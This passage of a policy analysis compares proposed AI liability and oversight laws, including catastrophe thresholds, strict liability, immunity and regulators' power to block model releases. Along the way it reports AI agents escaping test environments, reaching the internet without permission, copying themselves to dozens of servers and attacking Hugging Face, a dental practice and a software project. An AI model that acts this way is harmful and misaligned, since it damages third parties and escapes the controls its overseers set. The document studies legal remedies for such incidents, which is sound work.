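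Neither immunity bill would have protected OpenAI. Hugging Face was not a professional's client, and the damage was too small for SB 3444. If the damage had passed $1 billion, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it published a report upon releasing the model, which it never did release. But it could have relied on an exception for models that the developer reasonably expects to be no riskier than one it has already evaluated.

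### The altered drone

Suppose the courier firm had sold its altered drone to the caterer in Albuquerque instead of Cologne. Only the AI LEAD Act would clearly give the injured spectator a new claim. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include the drone's control software.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, the courier firm is liable as a developer if the drone's maker neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. If the maker should have anticipated it, the firm may not be liable under this rule, but the maker is more likely to be, because it is liable for defects that appear in foreseeable misuse. The spectator therefore has a reasonable claim against one of them. She could also sue the caterer if flying over a banned area counts as intentional misuse.

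The Institute's bills exclude software built for a single well-defined task, so they would not cover the drone unless it ran a general-purpose model. A broken shoulder is also far below the catastrophe threshold. Neither immunity bill would affect her claim.

### The agent with 40 copies

Now suppose the dental practice is in Ohio and belongs to one dentist, who can sue as an individual. The agent's creator has vanished, but the dentist knows which company published the open-weight model. Under the AI LEAD Act, she could claim the cost of rebuilding her patient records if she proved that the model was defective when the company published it. The company would reply that the model worked normally and that the creator's instructions caused the harm.

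The bill makes a deployer liable in place of a missing developer, but it has no similar rule for when the deployer is missing. The hosting companies would argue, probably correctly, that they rent out computers and do not use or operate an AI system.

The catastrophe bill would fail her twice over. Her loss is about $120,000, so the 40 copies would need to do the same to more than 8,300 practices in a year to cause $1 billion of damage. The model is probably also too small. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in tests by Air and colleagues, has 27 billion parameters. On the usual estimate, its training would pass the threshold only after

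10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 27 billion) ≈ 620 trillion tokens

which is far more text than developers normally use. So a bill written with runaway AI in mind could miss models that have already shown they can copy themselves.

The product bill might cover the model, because coverage depends on what a model can do and the bill sets no minimum computing power. The dentist would still have to show that lost records are a kind of harm her state's product law compensates. The SAFE and CLAIM drafts would help her only if a developer is also liable for agents that strangers build from its published model. The immunity bills make no difference, since no professional was using the agent to serve her and her loss is too small for SB 3444.

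### The renewed call for a European law

Members of the European Parliament are again asking for liability rules after the European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025. In an interview with Jahangir, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among them. Uuk summarises their complaint: the public and European businesses are not fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

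Virkkunen's answer may be right about prevention, but it does not address compensation. A fine under the AI Act punishes a developer but does not pay the hosting company in Munich for the servers that the developer's model wrecked. The company also has no claim under the new Product Liability Directive.

Parliament cannot start the process, because only the Commission can formally propose such a law. In 2020 Parliament asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, with caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The Commission responded two years later with the weaker, fault-based directive that it has withdrawn. Parliament's 2020 plan applied strict liability only to systems on an official list, so even that plan might not have helped the Munich company. A revived law would have to cover businesses and unreleased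 models to close the gap that Parliament's members complain about.

### Fault, strict liability or immunity

The main argument for a fault standard is that it requires companies to take only the precautions worth taking, and that a developer that has taken them should not have to pay for an accident nobody could reasonably have prevented. Congress could also strengthen negligence law without replacing it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, that would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. That would deal with one of the first obstacles facing the wholesaler's customer, which cannot be sure the model's developer owes it any duty.

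Supporters of strict liability reply that victims cannot prove carelessness without records that only the developer has. They also make an economic argument, which Steven Shavell set out in 1980, that negligence law gives a company a reason to be careful but no reason to do less of an activity that stays dangerous even when done carefully.

In the earlier example of a month of hacking tests, a developer that allowed its agents to reach only approved sites was being careful, but it still left $300,000 of expected harm to other people. If the tests are worth $200,000 to the developer after it has paid for precautions, it runs them under negligence law because it would owe its victims nothing, even though the expected harm exceeds the benefit by $100,000. Under strict liability the developer cancels the tests, because it would have to pay for the harm.

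The best reply uses the same arithmetic. Suppose the results would also save other companies $500,000 by revealing weaknesses they can fix. The tests are now clearly worth running:

$200,000 + $500,000 − $300,000 = $400,000

A strictly liable developer cancels the safety tests, because it pays for all the harm and receives less than a third of the benefit. This is a serious objection to strict liability for such tests, but a weaker one for products that companies sell, since customers pay for much of the benefit. A government that wanted the tests to go ahead could pay for some of them, which would be fairer than leaving the cost with whichever company the agents happened to attack.

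Axios points out that liability gives companies a reason to build in protections before they release a model. A catastrophe threshold weakens that incentive, because the special rule doesn't cover smaller accidents and a developer may be unable to pay for the largest ones. The Institute chose a threshold so that its bill would cover only disasters, and victims of smaller accidents could still use ordinary law. But the Hugging Face and dental cases show that ordinary law often fails those victims.

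The case for conditional immunity is stronger than its critics usually admit. The disclosure it requires lets customers, insurers and regulators look for problems before anyone is harmed, whereas a lawsuit comes afterward and may take years. A predictable rule also keeps careful companies from abandoning useful products for fear of an enormous verdict. And if a disaster would bankrupt the developer anyway, victims lose less from the immunity than the full amount of their damages, since the developer could not have paid them in full.

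The public gets little in return. SB 3444 requires a "high-level summary" of the developer's safety measures and lets the developer redact parts of it. A developer with a similar plan can also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted. Victims of a billion-dollar disaster would give up their claims for documents that largely exist already.

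A better bargain would let disclosure reduce a developer's liability without eliminating it. A developer that gave independent investigators its full test records could be liable only for carelessness, while one that kept them secret would be strictly liable. This would reward openness and still let victims of careless developers sue. Haykel also suggests looking for ways to combine the approaches.

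### Whether liability would end open-weight release

Many people who support some liability for AI companies would still exempt those that publish their model weights. One set of proposals summarised by The Fulcrum would protect developers whenever a third party misuses their tools. The case for protection is stronger for open-weight models because their developers cannot monitor or recall the copies. These developers may also earn nothing from most users, so they could not raise prices to cover the risk of liability and might sensibly stop publishing.

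How convincing this argument is depends on the bill. The Institute's catastrophe bill makes a developer pay only for foreseeable catastrophes, for five years after release, and only if the model passes the threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier fine-tuning example took about 6.3 × 10²⁴, roughly one-sixteenth of the threshold. The bill would not cover most published models, though it might cover the largest.

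The objection is stronger against the product bill, which sets no minimum for computing power or harm. A developer would remain liable for changes it should have known the release would make possible, and nearly everyone knows that people can remove a model's safeguards. A small company could reasonably decide that publishing was no longer worth the risk.

The AI LEAD Act could indirectly discourage the use of open-weight models. Many good ones come from Chinese companies, such as Alibaba and Z.ai. The bill would require foreign developers to name a representative in the United States to receive court papers. If an American business used a model whose developer could not be sued, the business would be liable for the model's defects. It might well choose a closed model from an American company, even if the open one was just as safe.

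Supporters of liability can fairly reply that someone has to bear the cost, and that a developer who publishes a dangerous model has more control over the risk than a dentist who has never heard of it. The developer can test the model, offer it through its own servers for a few months, and publish the files only if nothing alarming happens.

A reasonable compromise would make developers pay only for harm that their release made more likely, so the first company to publish a model with a dangerous new ability would owe far more than one that published an equivalent model later. Courts would find it difficult to judge how much a release raised the risk of harm, but that is close to the question that matters when a developer decides whether to publish.

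### Powers to block a model

The best argument for letting a regulator block a release is that no court can get back every copy of a model once its developer publishes it. The AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, is an early proposal of this kind. It would ban developers that did not take part in federal testing from releasing advanced models, including open-source ones, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

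The FRONTIER Act was more modest when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Trahan among the co-sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have required audits, incident reports and risk assessments. It would also have overridden some state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, warned that if a court struck down the bill's transparency duties, the ban on state rules could survive. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

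The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues explain that FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards, while MONITOR would require approval before a developer can release an advanced model. Schiff announced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. It could also require limits on how fast a company's models improve.

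In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a plan to require companies to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block unsafe releases, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The plan would also override state AI laws.

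Anthropic circulated a weaker proposal to lawmakers, which Politico published on 16 October. Under it, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block a model. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gives the threshold as an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that this let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. Neely replies that a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms acceptable, but he also asks whether a company should write the test it has to obey.

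The more detailed criticisms are harder to answer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

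The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on consumer protection and nuisance law, but OpenAI could argue that a similar rule barred the court from halting its tests.

Going to a judge need not take long. The draft's main weakness is what the department would have to prove. Hashim still credits the draft with good rules on company security and ways of handling escapes from test environments. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

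A power to block releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model was never a candidate for release. SAFE's checks before internal use come closer to preventing it, but the attack happened during a test of the models' capabilities. A government evaluator running the same test would also have needed a secure environment, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it.

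An emergency order could have stopped OpenAI's tests in early July if officials had known about the earlier warnings. SAFE would make such orders available almost immediately, although most of its other rules would start after 18 months. Officials would also need timely reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, that required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days even if nobody was harmed. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If that had counted as a critical incident under such a rule, the government would have heard about it in June, several weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.
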